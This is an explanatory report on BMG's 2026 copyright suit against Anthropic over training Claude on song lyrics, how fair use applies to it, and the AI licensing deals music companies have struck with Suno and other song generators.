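# BMG's lawsuit against Anthropic and its AI licensing deals: what they mean for fair use

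## Why does it matter whether BMG licenses its songs to AI companies?

On 17 March 2026 the music company BMG sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, in a federal court in California. BMG's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Anthropic copied the company's song lyrics to train Claude and needed permission to do so. In a parallel case that other music publishers brought in 2023, Anthropic has answered the same charge by arguing that training on lyrics is fair use, which is copying that US copyright law allows without the owner's consent and without payment. On 12 August 2026, BMG sold a licence to Suno, a different AI company. The sale matters because judges who weigh a fair-use defence consider whether the copying harmed the market for the work, and BMG can now cite Suno as a buyer. It does not settle whether AI companies need permission, because a company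 may pay for a licence to end a dispute, or to get something that copying alone would not give it, even if the law lets it copy songs without paying.

BMG dates from 2008 and describes itself as the world's fourth-largest music company, with rights in nearly four million songs. On 1 September 2026 it merged with Concord, another music company, to form a company that keeps the BMG name and is about 67% owned by the German media group Bertelsmann, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The BMG and Concord merger is complete* (2026). Concord is one of the publishers suing Anthropic in the parallel case, so the merged company has an interest in both lawsuits.

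Anthropic's main products are the Claude models, which generate text in reply to typed requests. Suno generates whole songs, with voices and instruments, from a user's description. Suno claims more than 100 million users and raised money in June 2026 at a $5.4 billion valuation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*.

BMG's lawyers sent Anthropic a cease-and-desist letter on 24 December 2025 and, BMG says, got no answer. BMG sued in March 2026. On 20 April, in the parallel case (usually called Concord I), Anthropic asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. It argued that training on lyrics is fair use and that the publishers cannot claim a market in training licences, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The Suno deal came in August, so BMG could not cite it when it sued.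 The lyric licences described in BMG's complaint were of an older kind, with websites that display the words of songs.

Neither case has resolved the fair-use question yet. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 13 October motion in BMG's suit challenges other claims but not the training claim. Judge Eumi Lee is presiding over both cases. She heard the fair-use arguments in Concord I on 21 October but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026).

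### Songs, recordings and lyrics

US law treats a song and a recording of that song as separate works, often with separate owners. A music publisher usually controls the composition, which is the song's music and words, while a record label usually controls the sound recording, which is one particular recorded performance. BMG names "What a Wonderful World" among its compositions. Louis Armstrong's 1967 record and each later cover version are different sound recordings of that composition. A film-maker who wants to play Armstrong's recording over the closing credits needs permission from both the label and the publisher, but someone who wants to print the words on a tea towel needs only the publisher's permission.

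Lyrics are part of a song's composition, so BMG's lawsuit against Anthropic involves only its publishing business. The suit is mostly about lyrics, though it also mentions sheet music in songbooks that Anthropic allegedly downloaded. BMG also has a record business, and the Suno agreement covers both businesses, for artists and songwriters who choose to take part. The rights BMG licensed in August therefore overlap with the rights it is suing over, but are not identical to them.

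### Training on text and training on sound

Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Building one starts with collecting an enormous amount of writing. BMG alleges that Anthropic used web crawlers, ready-made datasets, scanned books and files from pirate libraries. Software then removes unwanted material, splits the rest into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers.

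Training is a very long series of prediction exercises. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, such as "Amazing grace, how sweet the", and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, "sound", and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make "sound" more probable next time. It repeats this across the whole collection. Developers then tune the model further, using feedback from people and other AI systems, to bring its replies closer to what the developers want.

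The developer keeps the parameters and sells access to them. A text that recurs often in the training data, as a famous lyric does across hundreds of websites, can affect the parameters so strongly that the model reproduces it almost word for word. BMG describes training as "memorizing the text corpus", which is too strong as a general account because models retain most of their training text only as loose statistical patterns. But BMG's objection to training doesn't depend on that description. It also objects to the copies that Anthropic allegedly made when it downloaded, cleaned and processed the lyrics, and Anthropic would have made those copies whether or not Claude can reproduce any of them.

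A music generator works in a similar way with audio. A digital recording has many thousands of measurements per second, which are hard to predict one by one, so developers commonly compress each track into a shorter sequence of codes. They train a model to produce codes that fit a description or a set of lyrics, and a second program turns the codes into a track people can listen to. Designs vary, and some generators start from random noise and refine it in steps. Suno's newest models, which it launched in partnership with BMG and Warner Music, let users make new music that draws on the licensed work of participating artists, according to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*.

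Anyone who trains a music generator on a recording copies both the recording and the composition in it, which is presumably why Suno licensed both. According to BMG, Anthropic used lyrics as one part of a vast collection of text. The price Suno will pay for music to build a music product doesn't necessarily show what a lyric is worth to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot.

### The four factors of fair use

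Copyright gives owners the exclusive right to copy their works, subject to exceptions. Congress wrote the fair-use exception into the Copyright Act at *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights*, with criticism, news reporting, teaching and research among its examples of purposes that may qualify. The section contains no formula. Judges must consider at least these four factors and weigh them together:

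1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask here whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's. Anthropic sells Claude, which counts against it, but it argues that training on lyrics alongside billions of other works is transformative.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative writing gets stronger protection than factual writing, and song lyrics are about as creative as text gets, so BMG has the better of this one.
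3. The amount of the work that the copier used, relative to the whole. Training generally involves copying entire lyrics. That looks bad for Anthropic, although the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, has accepted that extensive copying may be reasonable where a transformative purpose requires it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*.
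4. The effect of the use on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work", in the statutory text that LII (2011), a legal information service at Cornell, publishes.

BMG's licensing matters mainly under the fourth factor, which considers harm to the "potential market" for a work. An owner can therefore object to losing sales it might have made as well as sales it used to make. In its 2025 report on AI training, summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Copyright Office noted that the Supreme Court has twice called this factor "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". The Office added that the factor's weight varies with the amount of harm and the strength of the other factors. A very transformative use can still be fair despite market harm that might defeat a barely transformative one.

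The burden of proof also affects how much a licence matters as evidence. BMG has to prove that it owns the songs and that Anthropic copied them. Anthropic then has to establish fair use, which the Supreme Court has traditionally classed as an affirmative defence, according to the reference site EncycloReader. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Court observed that a defendant would have difficulty carrying that burden without favourable evidence about the relevant markets. BMG therefore does not formally have to prove that it lost money to defeat the defence. In practice both sides submit evidence, and a signed deal with an AI company makes it harder for a defendant to argue that no market for such deals exists.

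### Substitution, dilution and the unpaid fee

BMG alleges that Anthropic's unlicensed training harmed the market for BMG's songs in three ways: by creating substitutes for them, by diluting the market, and by depriving BMG of licence fees. Each claim needs different evidence, so it helps to follow one song through all three.

Substitution happens when people use the copy, or the AI's output, in place of the original or a licensed version. If someone asks Claude for the words of "What a Wonderful World" and Claude supplies them, that person has no reason to visit LyricFind or Musixmatch, sites that display BMG's lyrics under licence. BMG says that Anthropic steers people away from licensed sources in this way and so reduces BMG's licensing revenue. Anthropic can reduce this kind of substitution by improving the filters that stop Claude from reciting lyrics.

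Market dilution can occur even when an AI's output copies nothing. A greetings-card company that could pay to print lines from "What a Wonderful World" might instead ask Claude for a new verse about the beauty of the world that borrows nothing from the song. One such verse makes no difference to BMG, but millions might lower what people will pay for a lyric. The Copyright Office endorsed this theory in its 2025 report but conceded that it was in "uncharted territory", as Lowenstein Sandler notes. Courts have long recognised lost sales and lost licensing opportunities as harms. Dilution is hard to prove for a particular song because the owner has to separate the effect of AI verses from everything else that affects the price of a lyric.

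Suppose that Anthropic copies "What a Wonderful World" from a web page and trains Claude on it, but Claude never outputs any of the lyrics or writes a verse that competes with them. This wouldn't draw visitors away from lyrics sites or change any card company's plans. BMG would still say that it lost the fee Anthropic should have paid for permission to train. This harm, known as lost licence fees, arises when Anthropic copies the song, so filters on Claude's output don't reduce it.

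Licensing deals are most directly relevant to lost licence fees. A court can infer from Suno's payment that at least one AI company was willing to pay to use BMG's catalogue, which makes it harder to dismiss the lost fee as imaginary. The payment doesn't show that Claude's users have stopped visiting lyrics sites, or that machine-made verses have lowered the price of a song. The argument from lost fees also risks being circular, because an owner loses a fee only if it had a right to charge one, and that right is in dispute. Courts limit this problem by counting lost licensing only where the market is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", according to Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog. A deal like Suno's is evidence that some kind of market is developing, but it is only partial evidence of a market for training a text model on lyrics, as Anthropic did, because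 Suno's licence is for a music generator.

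## What does BMG accuse Anthropic of, and where does the case stand?

BMG filed its complaint almost five months before the Suno deal. The complaint mostly describes how Anthropic allegedly copied song lyrics, and only a handful of its 152 paragraphs concern licensing. It lists 493 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *BMG sues Anthropic for infringement, alleging AI firm's $380B valuation was built*. Manatt, BMG's law firm, says they include works by Justin Bieber, Bruno Mars and the Rolling Stones. BMG describes the list as a sample, and it covers about one in 8,000 of the nearly four million compositions BMG controls.

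No court has yet decided whether BMG's allegations are true. BMG makes many of them "upon information and belief", which means it believes them but can't yet prove them. It expects to get the missing evidence in discovery, when each side has to hand over documents. The piracy allegations have more support, because BMG takes many of those facts from rulings in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an earlier suit by book authors. But those rulings were about books in general, and BMG still has to show that its songs were in the pirated files.

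### How Anthropic allegedly got the lyrics

BMG alleges that Anthropic used web crawlers to copy lyrics from the licensed lyric sites Musixmatch and LyricFind. BMG says it never gave Anthropic permission to copy them, from those sites or anywhere else.

BMG also alleges that Anthropic used two datasets compiled by others. One is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which Anthropic's researchers acknowledged using in a 2021 paper. BMG believes the archive includes pages from its licensed lyric sites. The other is The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. It contains Books3, a set of pirated books in which BMG says it has identified a Rolling Stones sheet-music anthology and a Justin Bieber songbook. The Pile also contains captions from 173,651 YouTube videos, which BMG says include the lyrics of "7 Rings" and "Rain on Me". These claims should be among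 the easier ones to check because outsiders have studied and indexed both datasets, while only Anthropic knows what its own crawlers collected.

BMG also accuses Anthropic of torrenting books, which means downloading them through a file-sharing system called BitTorrent. It alleges that an Anthropic co-founder downloaded at least 196,640 books from Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million from the pirate library LibGen in June 2022. Anthropic allegedly downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library, PiLiMi, the following month. BMG believes these files included songbooks and sheet music containing its works, such as "Sympathy for the Devil" and "Grenade."

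BitTorrent splits each file into pieces, and a user's computer normally starts sending pieces to other users while it is still downloading the rest. BMG therefore accuses Anthropic of distributing pirated songbooks as well as copying them. Copyright law treats distribution as a separate right, and BMG made torrenting a separate claim. This makes tactical sense because, even if a judge decides that training on lyrics is fair use, it is hard to see how uploading songbooks to other users helps train a model.

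Anthropic allegedly stored the pirated files in what BMG calls a "central library", along with other material, such as scans of printed books it had bought. BMG alleges that Anthropic chose only some of these works for training but meant to keep all of them "forever". BMG claims that a songbook Anthropic stored but never used for training is still an infringing copy.

### What Anthropic allegedly did with them

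A web page with lyrics usually also has menus, advertisements and a footer with a copyright notice. Developers use software to pull out the main text and discard the rest. BMG alleges that Anthropic tested at least three such programs and found that one, jusText, left in too much "useless junk". Anthropic allegedly preferred another, Newspaper, which was better at removing footers and copyright notices.

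US law calls the missing details copyright management information (CMI), which includes a work's title, its authors' names and its copyright notice. Section 1202(b) of the Copyright Act, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added, forbids people to remove CMI intentionally and without permission. They are liable only if they also knew, or had reason to know, that removing it would help or hide an infringement. BMG says Anthropic wanted to hide its copying. The choice of Newspaper doesn't prove much about motive, because an engineer who only wanted clean text for training might have chosen the same program.

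BMG alleges that Anthropic made new copies of the lyrics at each stage of preparing and training a model, and again for each new Claude model. BMG's main evidence that its songs were in the training data is that Claude could recite them. If Claude recites a long lyric almost exactly, it is reasonable to infer that the lyric was in the training data, but this doesn't show where the lyric came from. Claude could have learned "Uptown Funk" from a licensed site, a fan page, a video caption or a pirated songbook, and probably from several of these.

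The last set of allegations concerns what Claude writes. BMG says that Claude gave users all or much of the lyrics to songs including "What a Wonderful World", "Kryptonite" and "Uptown Funk" when they asked for them. It also says that Claude has mixed existing lyrics into songs that users had asked to be original. BMG cites messages from before Claude's public release to show that Anthropic knew this could happen. In one, from February 2022, co-founder Tom Brown asked Claude for the lyrics of Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row", a song BMG doesn't claim to own. The message is evidence that people at Anthropic were curious whether Claude could recite lyrics, but it doesn't show that they designed it to.

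Anthropic has since added filters to Claude, and in January 2025 it agreed with the publishers in Concord I to keep them in place. BMG believes these newer filters cover only the songs in that case, which would leave most of BMG's catalogue unprotected. In October, Anthropic used BMG's description of the filters as the basis for an argument.

In its March complaint, BMG also sought to hold Anthropic liable for its users' infringement. It claimed contributory infringement (knowingly helping or encouraging someone else to infringe) and vicarious infringement (profiting from infringement that the defendant could have stopped). Anthropic promises to defend business customers against copyright suits over their authorised use of Claude, and BMG argued that this shows Anthropic expects infringement. But companies also insure against fires they don't expect to have, so the promise is weak proof of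 knowledge.

### Licensing in the complaint

BMG describes licensing as the backbone of music publishing. It licenses lyrics to websites, which normally print the song's title and writers alongside the words, and shares the income with its songwriters. BMG says Anthropic never tried to license its songs or discussed doing so, and did not answer the cease-and-desist letter of December 2025.

The complaint includes some evidence that Anthropic considered paying for text. Tom Turvey, who ran its book-scanning programme, briefly pursued licences with book publishers and then let the talks "wither", according to the *Bartz* rulings that BMG cites. Chief executive Dario Amodei allegedly preferred torrenting because licensing would be a "legal/practice/business slog". This evidence suggests that Anthropic saw licences as possible but inconvenient. However, it is about books and doesn't show that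 anyone was selling licences to train on lyrics.

BMG's March complaint alleges that Anthropic deprived BMG of "significant license fees to which BMG is entitled". That is the closest it comes to claiming that Anthropic harmed a market for AI training licences. It doesn't name an AI company that had paid for lyrics, or suggest a price. BMG asserts that it was entitled to a fee, but Anthropic wouldn't owe one for training if training is fair use, which is in dispute.

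The omission probably does BMG little damage. Fair use is a defence, so BMG doesn't have to rebut it in a complaint and can produce evidence about licences later. BMG has also amended the complaint since March. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim for newer Claude* (2026) describes the amended version without mentioning a market for training licences, but it deals mainly with the claims that Anthropic wants dismissed.

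BMG was open to licensing music to AI companies when it sued. The day after it filed, a spokesperson told Music Business Worldwide that generative AI could enhance creativity "with appropriate permissions". The Suno deal is consistent with that position.

### What 493 songs could cost

A copyright owner who wins can seek either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which fall within a range set by Congress and don't require proof of loss. For BMG's list, the range under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act is as follows.

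| Level of award | Per song | For 493 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $750 | $369,750 |
| Maximum for ordinary infringement | $30,000 | $14.79 million |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $73.95 million |

The top figure is 200 times the bottom one, so it matters a great deal whether Anthropic infringed wilfully, meaning it knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. This gives BMG one reason to quote Amodei's remark about the "slog".

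BMG asks for up to $150,000 per song for "each distinct infringing activity", which could raise the total if a court made separate awards for training and torrenting. The statute makes that difficult because it provides one award per work for all of a defendant's infringements in a case. The CMI claim carries separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. At one violation per song, it would add between $1.23 million and $12.3 million.

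Even $73.95 million is about 0.02% of the $380 billion valuation that BMG cites for Anthropic. The other music suits are larger. Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed a second case, usually called Concord II, in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs, with potential damages above $3 billion. Sony and Warner sued over "tens of thousands" of compositions, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026). BMG could add songs to its list, but for now its case matters more for the legal questions it raises than for the money at stake.

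If BMG chose actual damages instead, the price of a licence would matter directly, because courts can measure a loss by the fee a willing buyer and seller would have agreed. With statutory damages, licensing evidence matters mainly for deciding whether Anthropic owes anything. BMG also wants an injunction, the destruction of infringing copies and an account of what Anthropic used for training.

### From March to the October motion

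BMG asked the court to treat its case as related to Concord I and Concord II, to avoid duplicated work and conflicting rulings, and Judge Lee now presides over all three.

The amended complaint appears to be narrower than the original. The March version had five claims: infringement through training and outputs, infringement through torrenting, contributory infringement, vicarious infringement, and removal of CMI. The CMI claim has moved from fifth to third, which suggests that BMG dropped the contributory and vicarious claims, the two about Claude's users. The reason may be a spring 2026 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed contributory infringement in a case involving the internet provider Cox Communications. After that ruling, the publishers in Concord II redirected their contributory claim from Anthropic to Amodei and co-founder Benjamin Mann, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's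 *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026).

On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss parts of the amended complaint. To decide such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would state a valid claim. PayAuthors describes two targets of the motion.

Anthropic wants the court to dismiss the claim over lyrics produced by Claude models released after October 2023, when the publishers filed Concord I. It argues that all six of BMG's examples come from tests that an investigator for those publishers described in 2023, so BMG has no example from a newer model. It adds that BMG itself says the later models have stronger filters. This looks like a good argument against the complaint as written, though BMG could answer it by getting a current Claude model to produce the lyrics to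 one of its songs. Anthropic has asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which would stop BMG from bringing the claim again.

Anthropic also wants the whole CMI claim dismissed, relying on a recent decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Lee. On 16 September 2026, in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) rejected a claim by programmers who had published code on the website GitHub. Their licences let others reuse the code on certain conditions, commonly including credit to the author. GitHub and OpenAI had trained the coding tools Copilot and Codex on public code, and the programmers complained that the tools could reproduce their work without credit.

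The Ninth Circuit accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. But it held that the tools create new works that never had CMI, rather than removing it from existing copies. The programmers lost even though they had included examples of nearly verbatim output. By the same reasoning, cutting the copyright line off a page of sheet music removes CMI, but writing out the song from memory without naming the composer does not.

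That weakens BMG's complaint that Claude recites lyrics without naming the songwriters, but it doesn't resolve the allegation that Anthropic used Newspaper to strip copyright notices before training. The programmers had a similar theory about training data, but the Ninth Circuit held that they had forfeited it and declined to consider it. Anthropic therefore needs other arguments against this allegation. It says that BMG hasn't plausibly alleged that anyone removed CMI from BMG's own songs during training, or that Anthropic had the knowledge that section 1202(b) requires.

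In the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Judge Lee let the Concord I publishers proceed with a CMI claim like BMG's. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025) reports that she relied partly on their allegation that Anthropic distributed lyrics knowing that the CMI was gone. She wrote that order eleven months before *Doe v. GitHub*, and some of its reasoning about outputs may no longer hold. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic, as the defendant in Concord I, alerted her to the new decision the day after it came out.

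Concord II offers a more recent hint. There too, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss only the output and CMI claims, while Amodei sought dismissal of the direct torrenting claim against him, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* reports that Judge Lee was due to hear both motions on 4 November. That day a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. If the judge dismissed only what the motions challenged, the training claim in that case is still pending. BMG might hope for the same chance to amend.

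Anthropic probably left the training claim out of its motion because such a motion takes the complaint's facts as given, while fair use usually depends on evidence about what the defendant did and how that affected the market. Judge Lee's fair-use ruling in Concord I will probably affect BMG's case.

The court will hear the motion on 24 February 2027, and there were no reports of a ruling in BMG's case by early December 2026. If Anthropic wins on both points, BMG will still have its claims over training, torrenting and the older models' outputs. But it will find it harder to argue that today's Claude takes visitors from licensed lyric sites, and will have more reason to rely on the fees Anthropic never paid.

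## What have BMG and other music companies licensed to AI companies?

BMG has licensed recordings and compositions to Suno for a product that generates songs. Most of the other AI licences that music companies have announced since 2025 are also for song generators or remix tools. Developers of general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI, have bought licences from news publishers. No such developer pays to train on song lyrics in any of the deals described below, and BMG says Anthropic deprived it of that fee.

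### BMG's agreement with Suno

BMG and Suno announced their "global alliance" on 12 August 2026. The deal covers both BMG's record business and its music publishing business, according to Bertelsmann's *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026). Co-writers often have different publishers, so BMG controls only part of some compositions, and Suno may need other companies' permission to use those songs.

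BMG said that artists and songwriters "who choose to participate" will be paid and have their rights protected, but it didn't explain exactly what they are choosing. MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal* took it to mean that Suno gets a licence only to the music of people who opt in, and will pay them for training on it. BMG's published statement doesn't mention training. The choice might apply only to products built around a particular artist, such as a tool for remixing that artist's songs. Warner Music Group, which made a deal with Suno in November 2025, described an opt-in for the use of artists' names, voices and compositions "in new AI songs". That opt-in seems to cover what Suno's users make rather than what Suno trains on.

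If songwriters have to opt in before Suno may train on their work, the training licence could cover only a small part of BMG's catalogue. BMG's announcement names no participants, so it is unclear whether the deal covers "What a Wonderful World" or any of the other 492 songs in the lawsuit. BMG made the announcement before it merged with Concord, and didn't mention Concord's songs.

BMG promised "clear economics" but gave no figures. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reported that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said Suno's agreements with music companies include a share of revenue but declined to disclose the terms. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* reported that Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told his staff that Warner's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's more than two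 million paying subscribers. BMG's terms may differ from Warner's.

A revenue share is hard to convert into the price of a training licence. Suno's partners earn more when Suno sells more subscriptions, and the money may pay for several things, including training and later remix tools. The companies haven't announced how Suno divides the money among its partners, between recordings and compositions, or between training and other uses. A court would need those details to work out from the revenue share what Anthropic should have paid for a lyric.

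The licensing payments are probably modest so far. Axios put Suno's annual recurring revenue at more than $300 million as of February 2026. If Suno paid rightsholders a third of $300 million, a share chosen only for illustration, they would split $100 million a year. BMG alone had revenue of about $1.02 billion in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide.

The agreement also settles Suno's past use of BMG's recordings and compositions. BMG and Suno mentioned no lawsuit between them, but BMG evidently believed it had a claim. Any money Suno paid was therefore partly for a release from that claim and partly for permission to use the music in the future, and outsiders can't tell how much was for each.

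Suno offered BMG benefits besides money. In *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG* (2026), Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said the companies would work more closely on Suno's programmes for independent artists, which provide funding, mentoring and marketing. These benefits make it harder to work out the price of the music itself.

### Why did BMG license Suno but sue Anthropic?

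Celine Joshua, BMG's executive vice president for global marketing and streaming, gave the company's reasons in August. She said the future of AI in music depends on whether artists and songwriters stay at the centre of it and "share in the value it creates". She called choice "the guiding principle".

BMG also pointed to safeguards that Suno had announced in the days before the deal. Suno promised to limit subscribers' downloads and to add watermarks and fingerprinting so that other companies can recognise its songs. These safeguards may matter to BMG as much as the fees do, because they make it harder to flood streaming services with AI-generated tracks that compete with BMG's.

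Warner has been more open about its commercial reasoning. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal*, Kyncl argued that Suno already had a large audience, and that if music companies shut it down, its users might move to an unlicensed open-source model that nobody could reach. He compared the situation to the early years of YouTube, his former employer, when the music industry went from suing the site to earning billions of dollars from it. BMG may have reasoned the same way, though Joshua didn't say so.

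BMG doesn't appear to have publicly compared Suno with Anthropic. The closest it came was a statement in March, the day after it sued Anthropic. Music Business Worldwide's *BMG sues Anthropic for infringement* reported that a BMG spokesperson said training on works from "unauthorized torrent sites" fell short of what the AI community should expect of a responsible company. The spokesperson also called copyright protection and fair payment "non-negotiable".

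The complaint about sources would also apply to Suno. On 1 September 2026, Suno admitted in court that it had obtained training audio from YouTube using the downloading program YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* also mentions a 2026 leak showing that Suno had scraped decades' worth of music and podcasts from YouTube, Deezer and other services. The important difference for BMG is presumably that Suno reached an agreement over its past use of music and agreed to pay for future use, while BMG says Anthropic never answered its letter.

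Suno may be the only AI company with a licence from BMG. Coverage of the August deal mentions no earlier one. Music Week's *BMG revenue up 8% organically to €444m in first half of 2026* reports that when BMG's chief executive, Thomas Coesfeld, discussed AI in the company's results, he talked about using it inside BMG to find audiences and improve productivity. Neither is conclusive, because companies don't announce every licence. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform* reports that Klay, another AI music company, said in November 2025 that it was extending its licensing to independent labels and publishers, so Klay could have approached BMG.

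### What did Suno train v6 on?

Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026, four weeks after the BMG announcement. Only paying subscribers can use the main model, v6, and a less predictable version, v6-wild, but anyone can use v6-mini. Suno said it would retire all its earlier models (Shulman, 2026, *Introducing v6*). Axios reported that Suno had already agreed to replace its original model as part of its settlement with Warner.

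Brody said that Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data from its predecessors, with nothing from Universal or Sony. Music Business Worldwide quoted him as listing user data and data licensed from "these partners", which could include BMG. Axios reported more specifically that Suno trained v6 on user data and licensed Warner music. It said BMG's music was "now being added", along with music by participating artists from Believe, a French music company, and its distribution service TuneCore.

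Suno says the user data consists of people's preferences, not their uploaded audio. It generates two versions of each requested song and uses signals about which version the person prefers to learn what listeners enjoy.

If Axios is right, Suno finished the first v6 models before it used BMG's catalogue. Neither company has given a date for adding it. Brody declined to explain to Engadget how the models work. To add music to a finished model, Suno would normally have to train it further or train a new version.

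Separate rights in recordings and compositions complicate this account. Elektra, a Warner label, released Bruno Mars's recording of "Grenade", but BMG claims rights in the composition. If Suno trained v6 on that recording before the launch, it also copied the composition, even if it had not yet used any of BMG's own recordings.

Suno launched v6 without the catalogues of the two largest music companies, so it evidently didn't need every major catalogue to build a product it could sell. Brody said the partnerships were about building new products with artists and music companies, and that it was wrong to think of them as "acquiring the data to train our models". Suno has a reason to play down the value of the data, because it is still defending lawsuits over how it trained its earlier models. But its plans are consistent with what he said. Ali Gatie, a singer-songwriter, already lets fans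 use Suno to change the lyrics and production style of his songs.

A product like that probably needs a licence even if training is fair use. A remix of a Gatie song contains parts of the song, and Suno also needs his cooperation to offer something built around his name. Anthropic doesn't need to remix his songs or build a product around his name to train Claude on his lyrics. So some of the permissions Suno gets from music companies cover uses that have no close equivalent in BMG's case against Anthropic.

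### Deals by other music companies

BMG joined a market that had grown quickly over the previous year. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the song generators Suno and Udio. In October 2025 Universal settled with Udio and licensed its recordings and compositions to it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Warner settled with Udio three weeks later, in November, according to Music Week's *Warner Music Group signs AI licensing agreement with Udio*. It settled with Suno the same month. All three majors and their publishing arms also signed separate agreements with Klay that November, according to North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (2025).

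In March, trade groups for record companies, publishers and artists cited most of these deals, and several others, in RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). An amicus brief is an argument from someone who isn't a party to the case, and this one supports the publishers in Concord I. The market has grown since then. In September, ElevenLabs (2026), an AI audio company, announced its first licence from a major record company, Universal.

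| Parties | Date | Rights covered | AI product | Settled a lawsuit? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobalt and ElevenLabs | August 2025 | Compositions | Music generator | No | RIAA |
| Major publishers and Musixmatch | October 2025 | Lyrics, extent unclear | Lyrics and music-data services | No | RIAA |
| Universal and Udio | October 2025 | Recordings and compositions | Song creation and streaming | Yes | Music Business Worldwide |
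| Universal and Stability AI | October 2025 | Unclear | Tools for professional musicians | No | RIAA |
| Warner and Stability AI | November 2025 | Unclear | Music-making tools | No | RIAA |
| Warner and Udio | November 2025 | Recordings and compositions | Song creation and listening | Yes | Music Week |
| Universal, Sony and Warner, separately, with Klay | November 2025 | Recordings and compositions | Interactive listening | No | North State Journal |
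| Warner and Suno | November 2025 | Warner's music, including compositions | Song generator | Yes | Warner Music Group |
| Merlin and Udio | January 2026 | Independent labels' recordings | Song creation | No | RIAA |
| BMG and Suno | August 2026 | Recordings and compositions | Song generator | No, but settled past use | Bertelsmann |
| Believe and Suno | September 2026 | Music by participating artists | Song generator | No | Axios |
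| Universal and ElevenLabs | September 2026 | Music by participating artists and songwriters | Remixes and mashups | No | ElevenLabs |

Three of these deals ended lawsuits, and BMG's ended a dispute over past use. Most of the others involved companies that the licensors had not sued, so the market is not simply a by-product of litigation. The lawsuits may still have influenced it. When the majors sued Suno and Udio in 2024, other start-ups had a good reason to buy a licence before launching, whether or not they thought the law required one.

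Klay is probably the best evidence that an AI company will pay for training without being sued first. It said it had worked with the music industry on a licensing framework for more than a year, and that its model is "trained entirely on licensed music". The agreements give Klay access to the majors' catalogues for training, according to the law firm CMS, citing the news site Semafor. But Klay is also building a service that lets people interact with music as they listen, and it may need the music companies' cooperation for that too.

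The Stability AI deals are weaker evidence because the announcements don't establish that Stability AI paid for music to train on. Universal called its deal a "strategic alliance" to develop professional music-making tools, and Warner said it was working with Stability AI to build "responsible" ones. Companies can develop tools together without one selling the other a training licence.

Warner's agreement with Suno shows how hard it can be to determine the price of a training licence, even when one clearly exists. The deal ended a lawsuit and gave Suno music for training. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner, and neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Rolling Stone India. Music Business Worldwide heard that Warner also received shares in Suno. Even someone who knew the deal's total value would have to decide how much of it was for training.

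Kobalt is a music publisher, so its deal with ElevenLabs concerns compositions, the kind of work BMG is suing over. ElevenLabs guaranteed Kobalt "parity" with recorded music, according to the headline of a Music Business Worldwide report that the trade groups cite. On streaming services, recordings usually earn several times as much as the compositions in them. If parity means equal pay, ElevenLabs agreed to pay much more for compositions, relative to recordings, than streaming services do. That helps publishers argue that AI companies value compositions as well as recordings, though it doesn't set a separate price for lyrics.

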